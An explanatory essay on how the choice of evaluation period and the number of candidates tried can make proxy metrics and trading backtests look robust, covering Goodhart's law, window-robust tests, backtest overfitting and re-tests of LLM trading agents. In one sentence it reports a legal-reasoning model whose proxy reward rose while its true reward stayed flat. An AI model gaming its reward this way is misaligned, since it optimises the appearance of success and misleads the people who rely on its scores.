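# How the Choice of Evaluation Period Affects Whether a Proxy Metric Looks Robust

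## What an evaluation window is and what it can show about a proxy

A proxy metric is a quantity that people measure in place of a goal, the outcome they care about, because the goal is slow, costly or impossible to measure. A clinic that wants its patients to have fewer strokes over the next ten years (the goal) may track their blood pressure this month (the proxy). Developers of question-answering systems want explanations that help the reader, and mostly score them by their overlap with explanations that human annotators marked as correct. They assume that this score tracks how helpful the explanations are, but it may not. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers rate the output of ten such systems and found that the overlap scores correlated poorly with the ratings.

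People usually trust a proxy because it tracked the goal for a while. The evaluation window is the period, or the range of conditions, over which someone checked this. A shop that compares clicks with sales from January to March has an evaluation window of three months. The estimation window is the stretch of past data used to fit a model before anyone judges it. For example, a forecaster might fit an inflation equation on the years 1960 to 1999 and judge it on the decade after. A holdout is data that play no part in fitting or selection. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) describes the simplest kind for data ordered in time, where the model is fitted on the first part of the series and tested on the last.

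The estimation window often moves while the evaluation window stays fixed. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025), the first forecast uses data up to January 1980 to predict February 1980. The estimation window then grows one month at a time, and the model is refit at each step. The paper uses forecasts for dates up to December 1999 to choose the model's design, and forecasts for later dates, up to December 2024, to test it.

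In finance, a backtest simulates how a strategy would have performed on past data. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give the example of a rule that holds a stock whenever its average price over a short recent period exceeds its average over a longer one. The backtest adds up the profits and losses that this rule would have made. The most common summary of the result is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. A fund that beats Treasury bills by 6% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 12%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

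A Sharpe ratio from a backtest is an estimate, and often a rough one. Bailey and colleagues assume independent, normally distributed returns and a strategy whose true ratio is zero. The ratio estimated from one year of returns then has a standard deviation of about 1, so roughly one such strategy in six will show a ratio above 1. When a strategy relies on predictions from a machine-learning model, those predictions also contain errors. Barendse and Cheng (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning*, correct for these errors and find that the estimated ratios mostly change little, while their confidence intervals can become much wider or, in some settings, narrower.

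Even a perfect estimate would leave the main difficulty, which is that every such test uses data from inside the window to support a claim about conditions outside it. William Sharpe's slides *Mutual Fund Performance Measurement* use the mean and standard deviation of a fund's past 36 months to predict the mean and standard deviation for next month. The past 36 months justify that prediction only if next month will resemble them in the respects that matter.

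For a proxy, the premise has to cover more, because people will act on the proxy. Suppose three options have proxy scores of 1, 2 and 3 and goal values of 1, 3 and 2. The correlation is 0.5, but the option with the highest proxy score has only the second-highest goal value. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of risks from AI, makes the general point that a positive correlation in some reference set of cases is limited evidence, and that a proxy needs validation under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide.

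How much the premise has to assume depends on three properties of the window: where it falls, how long it is, and whether anyone can change it after seeing results. If a bank tested a mortgage score only while house prices were rising, it has no evidence of how the score performs when they fall. A six-month trial cannot detect a harm that takes two years to appear. An analyst who is free to stop, extend or repeat a test after looking at the results can get a favourable window from ordinary noise. Bailey and colleagues remark that even a holdout is open to doubt for this last reason if the researcher had access to the full sample all along.

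### A shift in the inputs and a shift in the relation

Conditions outside the window can differ from those inside it in two ways. Write X for the proxy, together with anything else that the evaluator measures alongside it, and Y for the goal. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that predict students' answers, starts from the standard decomposition of their joint distribution:

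P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X)

P(X) is how often each input occurs. P(Y | X) is the relation between the input and the goal, or how likely each value of the goal is for a given input. Statisticians call it covariate shift when only P(X) changes, and concept shift or concept drift when P(Y | X) changes.

A lender's credit score can become worse at separating people who default from people who repay for different reasons. The mix of applicants may have changed, with more of them now in a group that the score never ranked well, or a given score may now go with more defaults than it used to. To tell these causes apart, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes checking for a changed mix and changed inputs first, and attributing only the unexplained remainder to a changed relation between score and default.

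A shift in the inputs can be harmless. If one more point of the proxy goes with one more point of the goal everywhere, it doesn't matter that the window contained scores from 0 to 10 and later scores range from 20 to 30. More generally, given enough data, a model fitted to the old inputs is also right for the new ones if it is correctly specified, which means that the family of functions it can fit includes the true one. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) and *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) both explain this result, following work by Hidetoshi Shimodaira in 2000.

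This guarantee doesn't hold when the model is misspecified. Suppose the goal equals x − x²/20, where x is the proxy. Between x = 0 and x = 2, a straight line with a slope of about 1 fits well. At x = 20 the goal is back at zero, even though the relation hasn't changed. Shimodaira's remedy is to fit the model with more weight on the old cases that most resemble the new ones, which requires that such cases exist.

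An input shift is a reason to check a model's accuracy, but it doesn't establish that accuracy has dropped. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) examined how an AI system that classifies tumours in tissue images performed at two new sites. The images at both sites differed greatly from those at the original site, but accuracy dropped substantially at only one.

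If the relation P(Y | X) shifts, what the evaluator learned inside the window is out of date, and at least some values of the proxy give a wrong expectation of the goal. The error may be mild, as when a slope falls from 1 to 0.8 and still points in the right direction, but more data from the old conditions will not correct it. *Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024) derives the prediction error of a linear regression under such a shift and shows that it can rise as the training data grow, because the model learns the outdated relation more exactly. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that no method can be robust to arbitrary shifts of this kind. Someone has to collect new cases in which both the input and the outcome are known.

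The distinction between the two kinds of shift is less firm than it looks in the formula, because it depends on which variables count as inputs. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) notes that shifts in the relation between X and Y are common in tables of economic and social data, and gives missing variables as one cause. Adding the missing variable to X may show that the relation stayed the same and the inputs changed. The episode that gave Goodhart's law its name is an example.

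### Goodhart's observation and its four variants

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the growth of the money stock, a proxy they hoped to manage in order to keep inflation low. The case for this proxy rested on equations that used incomes, prices and interest rates to predict how much money people would hold. In Britain these equations had fitted data from the 1960s well.

*The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (Hacche, 1974), published by the Bank of England, fitted money-demand equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and compared their forecasts with the next ten quarters. Broad money (M3) grew faster than forecast in nine of the ten. In eight of them the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, which should happen in about one quarter out of twenty. The equation for narrow money (M1) did better, with only two errors that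 large. The equation for households' holdings of M3 made only one significant error in its first six quarters, so it would have passed a test that ended a year earlier, but its errors then grew steadily and reached almost four standard errors by early 1974.

Hacche considered faults in the equations but thought structural change was the most likely explanation. In September 1971, Britain lifted its ceilings on bank lending, and the big banks gave up their agreement on interest rates. The banks then started to compete for large deposits, which made it more attractive to hold money in a form that M3 includes.

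Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank who had worked on the earlier equations, said at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...", in the wording quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of the remark posted on a central banking blog, reports that each country had tended to pick the monetary aggregate whose link with incomes had looked most stable "up to the date of choosing", and that the chosen aggregates broke down worst. Control may have caused this, but anyone who picks the steadiest of several series over one period should expect it to be somewhat less steady afterwards, even without control.

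Later work disputes how far the money demand equations broke down. Taylor, in *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, added the interest rate on new high-interest chequing accounts to the equation, found no sign of instability in British broad money between 1964 and 1985, and forecast the last twenty quarters well. For M1, a 1978 Bank of England article, *A transactions demand for money*, said it was misleading to describe the relation as stable before 1972 and broken afterwards. It attributed much of the trouble to the earlier data, which had varied too little to estimate the relation precisely. Both findings suggest that the equations failed more because a poor model was given new inputs than because people's behaviour changed. Even so, the old equation failed those who relied on it. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve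 Bank of Australia paper, suggests that the simple link between money and incomes may have been "merely a correlation produced by a specific set of regulations".

Goodhart meant the remark half as a joke, and "Goodhart's law" now refers to several different things. Manheim and Garrabrant sort them into four variants by how selecting or acting on a proxy breaks its link with the goal.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form and cannot be avoided. If the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, choosing the option with the highest score also favors options whose noise happens to be high. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, an option that scores 4 has an expected goal value of 2. The relation between the proxy and the goal hasn't changed in this case, but people who expect a goal value of 4 have read too much into the score.

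In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the proxy to values never observed before, where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. Sometimes this happens because the model was a simplification that worked only in the middle of the range, like the straight line above. Sometimes a different process takes over, as it does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where wind speed no longer follows its usual relation to height.

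Causal Goodhart comes from the intervention itself. For example, someone uses measured wind speeds to site windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind. Or a teacher raises grades directly, and the grades no longer indicate what the pupils have learned.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. The usual example, which may be a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

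All four matter for AI systems, whose training applies a lot of optimisation pressure. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while its true reward stayed near zero. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) works out mathematically when further optimisation becomes useless and when it does harm.

### A worked example with two regimes

A small calculation shows how much can hang on where a window falls. Call a set of conditions under which the relation between proxy and goal stays constant a regime. A bank wants profit and uses the volume of its lending as a proxy. In regime A, an ordinary economy, raising the proxy by 1 raises the goal by 1. In regime B, a slump, the same step lowers the goal by 2. If the economy spends a share q of the time in B, the average effect of raising the proxy by 1 is

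(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−2) = 1 − 3q

At q = 0.2 the average is 0.4, so lending more is a good policy. At q = 1/3 the average is zero. At q = 0.5 it is −0.5, so the bank loses money by pursuing its proxy.

A window that lies wholly in A gives an effect of 1 whatever q is. Collecting more data inside that window only narrows the confidence interval around 1, so even a highly significant result can misstate the long-run average. A window that includes some of B can still mislead. If a share w of the window falls in B, the measured effect is 1 − 3w, which overstates the true average by 3(q − w) when w is less than q. With w = 0.25 and q = 0.4, the bank measures a gain of 0.25 but averages a loss of 0.2 in the long run.

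The chance that a window misses B depends on how the regimes are spread over time. Suppose q is again 0.4 and a test lasts six months. If each month fell into A or B independently, the chance of six months without any B would be 0.6 to the sixth power, or about 5%. If each regime lasts for many years, the chance is close to 60%, because nearly every six-month window lies in a single regime.

The bank can do better if it records which regime it is in and has data from both. The regime then becomes an input, and a change in q only shifts the inputs. The two effects stay at 1 and −2, and the bank weights them by the new shares. It still has to estimate the effect of −2 from observations made in a slump, and a window wholly in A contains none.

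## Choosing where the test period starts and ends

An analyst with ten years of results for a trading strategy can publish only the best year. The strategy may be worthless even if every published number is correct. As in regressional Goodhart, noise has usually raised the highest result.

### How much the best window overstates

Suppose that K windows give independent, normally distributed estimates of the same quantity, each with standard error s. On average, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by roughly

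s × √(2 ln K)

To see why, set the true value to 0 and s to 1, and call the highest estimate M. For any positive number t, e^(tM) is one of the K values e^(tZ), where Z is a single estimate, so it cannot exceed their sum. Each of those values has a mean of e^(t²/2), so the mean of e^(tM) is at most K × e^(t²/2). By Jensen's inequality, e raised to the power t × (mean of M) is no greater than the mean of e^(tM). Taking logarithms gives

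mean of M ≤ (ln K)/t + t/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln K), where it equals √(2 ln K). This value is an upper bound on the average, and a rather loose one when K is small. With ten windows the bound is 2.15 and the exact average is 1.54, while with a hundred they are 3.03 and 2.51. Much of the inflation comes from the first few windows, since choosing between only two already adds 0.56 standard errors.

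If a strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, its one-year estimates have a standard error of about 1. The best of ten separate one-year estimates averages about 1.54 and exceeds 1 about 82% of the time. The estimate from all ten years averages zero, with a standard error of 0.32. A reader who sees only the best year and applies the usual one-sided 5% threshold of 1.64 will find the result significant 40% of the time. A reader who knows that the analyst had ten years to choose from can keep the false positive rate at 5% by raising the threshold to 2.57.

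Choosing the best of K overlapping windows inflates the estimate less than choosing the best of K separate ones, because overlapping windows share noise. Two one-year windows that start a month apart have eleven months in common, so their estimates have a correlation of 11/12. The better of the two exceeds the true value by only 0.16 standard errors on average, compared with 0.56 for two separate years. Ten years of monthly data contain 109 one-year windows. The best of these exceeds the true value by more than 1.54 standard errors on average, which is the figure for the ten separate years alone, but by less than the 2.54 that 109 independent windows would give.

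An analyst who can also choose the length of the window will tend to end up with a short one, because short windows are noisier. Over six months the standard error of the Sharpe ratio is about 1.41, and the highest ratio among the twenty half-years in a decade averages 2.64 for the same worthless strategy. This can happen without a deliberate search. If twenty teams each test such a strategy on a different half-year and only the most successful team publishes, the published ratio also averages 2.64.

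All this assumes that the true value is the same in every window. When regimes differ, the best window may show an effect that is real but absent in other years. Correcting for the number of windows does not help with that, so the analyst has to look at the other years.

### Trading agents tested over other dates

Several research groups have built agents that use a large language model to trade stocks. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents in an earlier survey beat their strongest baselines by 15 to 30% in annualised return. Each agent had a single, short backtest with arbitrarily chosen dates.

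*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) re-tested two of these agents, FinMem and FinAgent, with a backtesting framework called FINSABER. FinMem (2023) stores past information in layers of memory that fade at different speeds. FinAgent (2024) adds price charts and software tools. Both decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold a given stock.

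FinMem's published results cover 6 October 2022 to 10 April 2023. On Tesla, it reported a gain of 62% and a Sharpe ratio of 2.68, while the stock lost 20%. It also had a higher Sharpe ratio than buying and holding the stock on Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft. But half a year is very little data, so the standard error of the Sharpe ratio is large, at 1.41, and even the Tesla ratio is only 1.9 standard errors above zero.

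Li and colleagues changed the run itself, the dates and the choice of stocks at different points. They first re-ran FinMem over the original dates, and much of the gain disappeared. The Tesla ratio fell to 0.93 with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model and to 0.40 with GPT-4o. On Amazon, the GPT-4o version lost 20%, whereas FinMem's developers had reported a gain of 5%. OpenAI released both models in 2024, after FinMem's publication, so the re-runs cannot have used the original model. Earlier studies had also left out details such as trading costs, so Li and colleagues had to choose their own values. This part of the decline is a failure to replicate and has nothing to do with the choice of dates.

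They then ran the agents on the same four stocks from 2004, or the earliest date with data, to 2024, in two-year windows starting one year apart. The default model was GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the Sharpe ratios for two of the stocks.

| Test | FinMem, Tesla | Buy and hold, Tesla | FinMem, Netflix | Buy and hold, Netflix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, Oct 2022 to Apr 2023 | 2.68 | −0.34 | 2.02 | 1.33 |
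| Re-run with GPT-4o-mini, same dates | 0.93 | −0.34 | 1.70 | 1.33 |
| Re-run with GPT-4o-mini, up to 2024 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

Comparing the two re-runs gives the cleanest estimate of the test period's effect, because they share the stocks and the model. FinMem's lead over buy and hold shrank from 1.27 to 0.01 on Tesla, and went from a lead of 0.38 to a deficit of 0.33 on Netflix. Buy and hold also did significantly better than FinMem on Amazon and Microsoft over the long period. Tesla remained FinMem's best case, with an average annual return of 42% against 38% for buy and hold, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.94).

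An appendix to the same study reports larger changes, but these may not be due to the test period alone. It compares FinMem's published results with results for a window that ends two months later, on 10 June 2023. FinMem's return on Microsoft goes from a gain of 23% to a loss of 22%, and its Sharpe ratio on Netflix falls from 2.02 to −0.48. Li and colleagues present this as evidence that short tests are unstable, but they took the figures for the longer window from a different paper, whose authors had run FinMem themselves.

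The longer test cannot be a continuation of the shorter one. FinMem would have had to lose 37% of its value between April and June to go from a 23% gain to a 22% loss, but its largest fall from a peak in the longer test was 29%. For Netflix, the required loss was 34% and the largest fall was 28%. At least part of the change must therefore come from differences between the two runs.

The appendix isolates the effect of the dates for simple trading rules, because Li and colleagues ran the same rules themselves over both windows. The longer window has two extra months. Buying and holding Amazon lost 13% in the shorter window and gained 2% in the longer one. A moving-average rule applied to Tesla gained 4% in the shorter window and 32% in the longer one.

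The choice of stocks also inflated the results. Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft are famous partly because their prices rose so much, and someone choosing stocks in 2004 would not have known to pick them. Li and colleagues therefore drew five stocks at random for each year from the companies then in the S&P 500, including ones that later left the stock exchange. Over 2004 to 2024, the average Sharpe ratio was 0.32 for buy and hold, 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. The new stocks can explain the further decline from the long test on four stocks, perhaps along with the switch from two-year to one-year windows. The dates cannot explain it, because both tests covered the same period.

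Li and colleagues also sorted the calendar years by the return on the S&P 500. In years when it rose by at least 20%, buy and hold had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61, FinAgent 0.12 and FinMem −0.19. In years when it fell by at least 20%, the ratios were −0.28, −0.38 and −0.97. Neither agent beat buy and hold in either kind of year, so a different mix of these years would not have put either agent ahead. The agents ran on 2024 models, and newer models may trade differently. The models' training data may also have included some of the test years, which should have improved the agents' results.

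### One benchmark with two conclusions

*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows how the test dates can change a ranking. It gave each of thirteen language models $100,000 to invest in twenty large American companies. The models traded once a day in a simulation of the market from 3 March to 30 June 2025. The baseline bought equal amounts of all twenty stocks and held them.

Ren and colleagues report that most models failed to beat the baseline in the first version of StockBench, but most succeeded in the revised version, where the baseline returned 0.4% and at one point had fallen 15.2% from its peak. One possible explanation is that the revised version used more favorable dates.

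The disagreement seems to come from how Chen and colleagues sum up their results rather than from the window, because they state both conclusions in one paper about one window. In the abstract, they say most agents struggle to outperform buy and hold. In the results section, they give the baseline the same 0.4% return and 15.2% fall, and conclude that most models beat it. Eight of the thirteen models beat it on return alone, and eleven did on a combined score for return and risk.

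The window does matter elsewhere in the paper. Chen and colleagues compared a falling market, from January to April 2025, with a rising one, from May to August. All the agents trailed the baseline in the first period and beat it in the second. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, moved from last place to first. A test over either period alone would have seemed conclusive, but the two tests would have ranked different models first.

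Some of that movement is probably noise. GPT-OSS-120B had the most variable returns of any model in the main test, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across repeated runs over the same dates. Most of the models' average returns in that test were within about 3 points of each other. The comparison also includes only one falling and one rising period, each four months long. The agents did well in the rising market, while Li and colleagues found the opposite for FinMem and FinAgent in good years. Both studies found that agents trailed buy and hold when prices fell.

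### Testing over all windows

One remedy is to compute the result for every window and judge the whole set by a stricter standard. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, developed this method for economic forecasts, where the researcher must choose an estimation window. Studies of exchange rates had used windows from 93 months to 104 quarters (26 years), and most reported results for only one window.

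Call the size of the estimation window R. A researcher fits two competing models on R observations, forecasts the next value, moves forward by one step and repeats this to the end of the sample. This yields P forecasts from each model. A larger R leaves fewer forecasts to judge, so R also determines where the evaluation window starts. The usual test statistic is

D(R) = √P × (average difference in loss) / (estimated standard deviation of the difference)

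where the loss is, for example, the squared forecast error, and the standard deviation allows for correlation over time. For a single R chosen in advance, the researcher concludes at the 5% level that one model is better if D(R) is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Rossi and Inoue compute D(R) for every R from 15% to 85% of the sample and use either the largest absolute value or the average absolute value. They derive the distribution of each when the models are equally good, which gives 5% critical values of 2.75 for the largest and 1.74 for the average. These values apply when neither model contains the other. If one model is an extended version of the other, a different statistic with its own critical values replaces D(R).

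The threshold of 2.75 is what a researcher would need for the best of about nine independent tests, even though a sample of 200 observations has 141 values of R to search. This difference gives a rough sense of how much the overlapping windows share.

Without the correction, searching across windows produces many false findings. In simulations with 200 observations and no true difference between the models, Rossi and Inoue searched all 141 windows and applied the ordinary critical value to the best one. The test had a nominal error rate of 5% but gave a false positive in 18 to 25% of cases, depending on the type of comparison. Trying only five window sizes raised the rate to between 13 and 15%. The error rate stays far above 5% however large the sample is.

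They then applied their tests to monthly exchange rates from 1973 to 2008, comparing two models with a forecast of no change, which economists have found very hard to beat. One model used differences in interest rates between countries. The other used differences in inflation and in how far output was from its trend, the two quantities in the Taylor rule for setting interest rates. The table counts the countries for which each model beat the no-change forecast at the 5% level.

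| Model | Single window of 120 months | Largest over all windows | Average over all windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates (8 countries) | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Taylor rule (9 countries) | 2 | 7 | 3 |

Searching across windows found more evidence of predictability than using the conventional window, even after correcting for the search. The evidence tended to appear at small values of R, which Rossi and Inoue take as a sign that the relations were unstable and that old data made the models' forecasts less accurate.

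The table also shows that the two robust tests measure different things. A large maximum means that the model helped for at least one window size, not that it works for all of them, and the average can still be poor. For Britain, the interest-rate model had a significant maximum of 9.06, but its average was −11.65 and its value at the conventional 120 months was −20.58. For one family of tests with short estimation windows, Rossi and Inoue use the smallest absolute value instead, and reject the null hypothesis only if it exceeds the ordinary critical value.

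Hansen and Timmermann independently developed a similar test in 2011 to address where to split a sample between fitting and testing. According to Rossi and Inoue, Hansen and Timmermann work with the p-values of the usual test across the possible splits, for models refitted on a growing stretch of data. They also calculate the test's power, but not how it is affected when a model's predictive ability changes over time. Even an honest researcher faces a trade-off in choosing the split, because an early split leaves little data for fitting the first forecasts and a late split leaves few forecasts to judge.

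### What the stricter test costs

Testing all windows lowers the chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose a researcher who fixes one window in advance has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with the threshold of 1.96. With a threshold of 2.75, the chance of detecting it in that same window falls to about 52%, and getting back to 80% would take roughly 65% more data. These figures somewhat overstate the loss, because the difference may also show up in another window.

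The power a researcher loses in practice depends on how good the single window would have been. Rossi and Inoue simulated 200 observations in which one of two models forecast better until a change partway through made them equally good. When the change came at observation 160, a single test with R = 40 detected the early advantage 83% of the time, and the test based on the largest value detected it 65% of the time. A single test with R = 160 would have detected it only 6% of the time, because the advantage had almost ended when the forecasts began. When the change came at observation 80, the single test with R = 40 detected the advantage 16% of the time, and the test based on the largest value detected it 8% of the time.

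In the simulations where one model extended the other, searching across windows lowered the detection rate only slightly and sometimes raised it. With a change at observation 80, the test detected the early advantage 90% of the time using R = 40 and 94% of the time using the largest value. Tests using the average did worse than tests using the largest value in nearly all of these simulations with a change, because the windows that miss a short-lived advantage pull the average down.

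These tests also don't correct for where the researcher starts and ends the sample. They cover every R within a given sample, but a study that stops just before a crisis can pass at every R. Rossi and Inoue also warn about searching over many pairs of countries and models, which their critical values don't account for.

Other methods aim to find one good estimation window. In *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014) balance the outdated data in a long window against the imprecise estimates from a short one. They cite Goyal and Welch's work on predicting stock returns from dividend ratios as evidence that relations in finance are unstable. They first test whether the relation has been constant, and use the full sample if they find no change. Otherwise they pick the window whose forecast is closest to that of a more flexible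 model fitted to recent data. If the relation drifts smoothly, the best window grows with the sample size to the power of two-thirds, so with eight times as much data, the best window is only four times as long.

*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2026) proposes a similar rule for estimating how large a portfolio's losses might be. Each day, the rule takes the longest window whose estimate does not fit recent data significantly worse than the estimates from shorter windows. In the paper's simulations, it often beat a fixed window, though not in every setting. Such rules can improve forecasts. Because they use only data from before each forecast, the analyst cannot pick the estimation window after seeing how the forecasts turned out, but can still choose the dates on which to judge the rule.

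## Trying many candidates on the same test period

An analyst can also keep the dates fixed and vary the strategy, for example by scoring fifty trading rules on the same five years and reporting the best one. The same arithmetic applies as for the best window, with candidates in place of windows. But candidates are much easier to add than windows, because a decade contains only ten separate years, while a rule with four adjustable settings can have thousands of versions.

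### When the holdout picks the winner

Suppose an analyst has 100 worthless trading rules and five years of data, and holds out the fifth year. If the analyst picks the rule with the best record over the first four years and tests only that rule on the fifth, its Sharpe ratio in the fifth year averages zero, however many rules there were, because luck in the first four years doesn't carry over. If the analyst instead scores all 100 rules on the fifth year and reports the best, that rule's Sharpe ratio averages 2.51. The fifth year has then been used for selection, so no untouched data remain for testing the rule.

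Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, go further and argue that a holdout cannot assess a backtest at all, because the method ignores how many configurations the researcher tried. That claim is too strong for a holdout that a researcher uses only once, on one strategy, but they also give practical reasons to doubt that researchers often use holdouts this way. Even a researcher who has never run a test on the last few years knows roughly how markets behaved in them. Holdouts also use up data. Bailey and colleagues cite advice against using one with fewer than 1,000 observations, or about 20 years of data for a strategy that trades weekly. And a researcher who reserves the latest years can't use them to design the strategy, although they are often the best guide to the future.

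*VST* (2026), in which AI agents search for trading signals, reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for the top 20 of 852 candidate portfolios. The paper warns that its holdout guards against the use of future information but not against results being inflated by selection among many candidates.

### The minimum backtest length

A longer test leaves less room for luck. In their paper on financial charlatanism, Bailey and colleagues turned this into a minimum length. Take N independent strategies whose true Sharpe ratio is zero. Over y years, each estimated annual ratio has a standard error of 1/√y. Write E(N) for the average highest value among N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The best of the N backtests then has an average ratio of

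E(N) / √y

Set this equal to S, a ratio that would impress an investor, and solve for y:

minimum length in years = (E(N) / S)²

With fewer years than this, the best of N worthless strategies will look impressive on average. For E(N), Bailey and colleagues use the approximation

E(N) ≈ (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))

where γ is about 0.577 (the Euler–Mascheroni constant) and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

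As an example with S = 1, they say that someone with five years of data should try no more than 45 independent configurations. This agrees with the formula: for N = 45, the two normal values are 2.01 and 2.40, and their weighted sum is 2.236, which squared gives 5.0 years. The exact value of E(45) is about 2.21, which gives 4.9 years. Replacing E(N) with its upper bound, √(2 ln N), would give 7.6 years.

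When a researcher tries 45 configurations of a worthless strategy, the best ratio averages 1 but exceeds 1 only 44% of the time, and the chance of exceeding 1 doesn't reach 95% until about 235 configurations. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say that a researcher who tries more than 45 is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless strategy with a ratio of 1. Still, a 44% chance of a false discovery is far too high. Reducing it to 5% with 45 configurations would take 9.3 years of data, so the minimum backtest length is only a lower bound on the data needed.

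The number of configurations needed to reach a given ratio by luck grows quickly with the length of the test. With one year of data, the best of four worthless strategies has a ratio slightly above 1 on average. With ten years, it takes more than 700 such strategies to reach the same level. But a computer can try 700 configurations in very little time, while getting another five years of prices means waiting five years.

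These figures assume independent trials. Two moving-average rules that differ by one day are nearly the same rule, so a search over thousands of rules may amount to far fewer independent trials. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating that smaller number with principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns account for most of the variation in the returns.

### Picking on one half and ranking on the other

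*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* proposes combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, which avoids estimating the number of independent trials. The method needs the full series of returns for every strategy the researcher tried.

The researcher puts these returns in a table with one row per day and one column per strategy, then cuts the rows into an even number of equal blocks. The next step is to list every way of assigning half the blocks to a selection set and the other half to a test set. For each division, the researcher finds the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio in the selection set and ranks it against all the others in the test set. With N strategies, the worst gets rank 1 and the best gets rank N. Dividing the rank by N + 1 gives a relative rank ω between 0 and 1, and its logit is

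λ = ln(ω / (1 − ω))

The logit is negative when the chosen strategy did worse than the median strategy in the test set. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of divisions in which this happens.

Take three strategies and four blocks, with these returns in per cent:

| | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 6 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 4 |
| Strategy 2 | −2 | 5 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
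| Strategy 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

To keep the arithmetic short, use the sum of the returns instead of the Sharpe ratio. Four blocks allow six divisions:

| Selection set | Returns of 1, 2, 3 | Winner | Test set | Returns of 1, 2, 3 | Winner's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7, 3, 5 | Strategy 1 | C, D | −3, 0, 4 | last |
| A, C | 3, −1, 4 | Strategy 3 | B, D | 1, 4, 5 | first |
| A, D | 6, −3, 4 | Strategy 1 | B, C | −2, 6, 5 | last |
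| B, C | −2, 6, 5 | Strategy 2 | A, D | 6, −3, 4 | last |
| B, D | 1, 4, 5 | Strategy 3 | A, C | 3, −1, 4 | first |
| C, D | −3, 0, 4 | Strategy 3 | A, B | 7, 3, 5 | middle |

The winner finishes last in three of the six divisions, so the probability of backtest overfitting is 50%. In the bottom row, the winner is the median strategy, so its logit is exactly zero. Counting that as a failure too would raise the probability to 67%, but this choice matters only when there are very few strategies. The winners averaged 5.3% in the selection sets but only 1.0% in the test sets, where a strategy picked at random would have earned 2.7%.

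Strategy 3 was still the best over the whole period and made money in every block. The 50% describes picking a winner from half of these data, and doesn't mean that Strategy 3 has a 50% chance of being worthless. Similarly, Bailey and colleagues point out that if all the strategies are good and nearly equal, the probability of overfitting will be high because their ranks depend mostly on noise.

For real data they recommend 16 blocks, which allow 12,870 divisions. The divisions all reuse the same 16 blocks, so they are not independent tests.

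In one demonstration, they generated about four years of random daily prices and searched 8,800 versions of a rule that trades on certain days of the month. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and the estimated probability of overfitting was 55%. They then repeated the test after adding a real effect to the first five trading days of each month. The best Sharpe ratio was only slightly higher, at 1.54, but the estimated probability of overfitting fell to 13%. In this example, the probability of overfitting distinguished the real pattern from the false one much more clearly than the Sharpe ratio did.

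They also simulated 99 strategies with a Sharpe ratio of 0 and one with a ratio of 1, over 1,000 days. The estimated probability was 70–80%. It rose to 75–85% with twice as many strategies and fell to 40–50% with twice as many days. These figures are higher than they would be for ordinary noise because Bailey and colleagues adjusted each worthless series to have a ratio of exactly zero over the full sample, so a strategy that gained in one half had to lose in the other. Without that adjustment, the winner among worthless strategies should finish below the median about half the time, which is close to the result for the random prices.

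### The deflated Sharpe ratio and the reality check

An investor who has to judge one reported strategy may prefer to correct its Sharpe ratio directly. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, adjust it for the number of trials and for returns that do not follow a normal distribution. As *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) sets it out, the formula is

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃ × SR + (g₄ − 1)/4 × SR²) )

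with the hurdle

SR₀ = √V × E(N)

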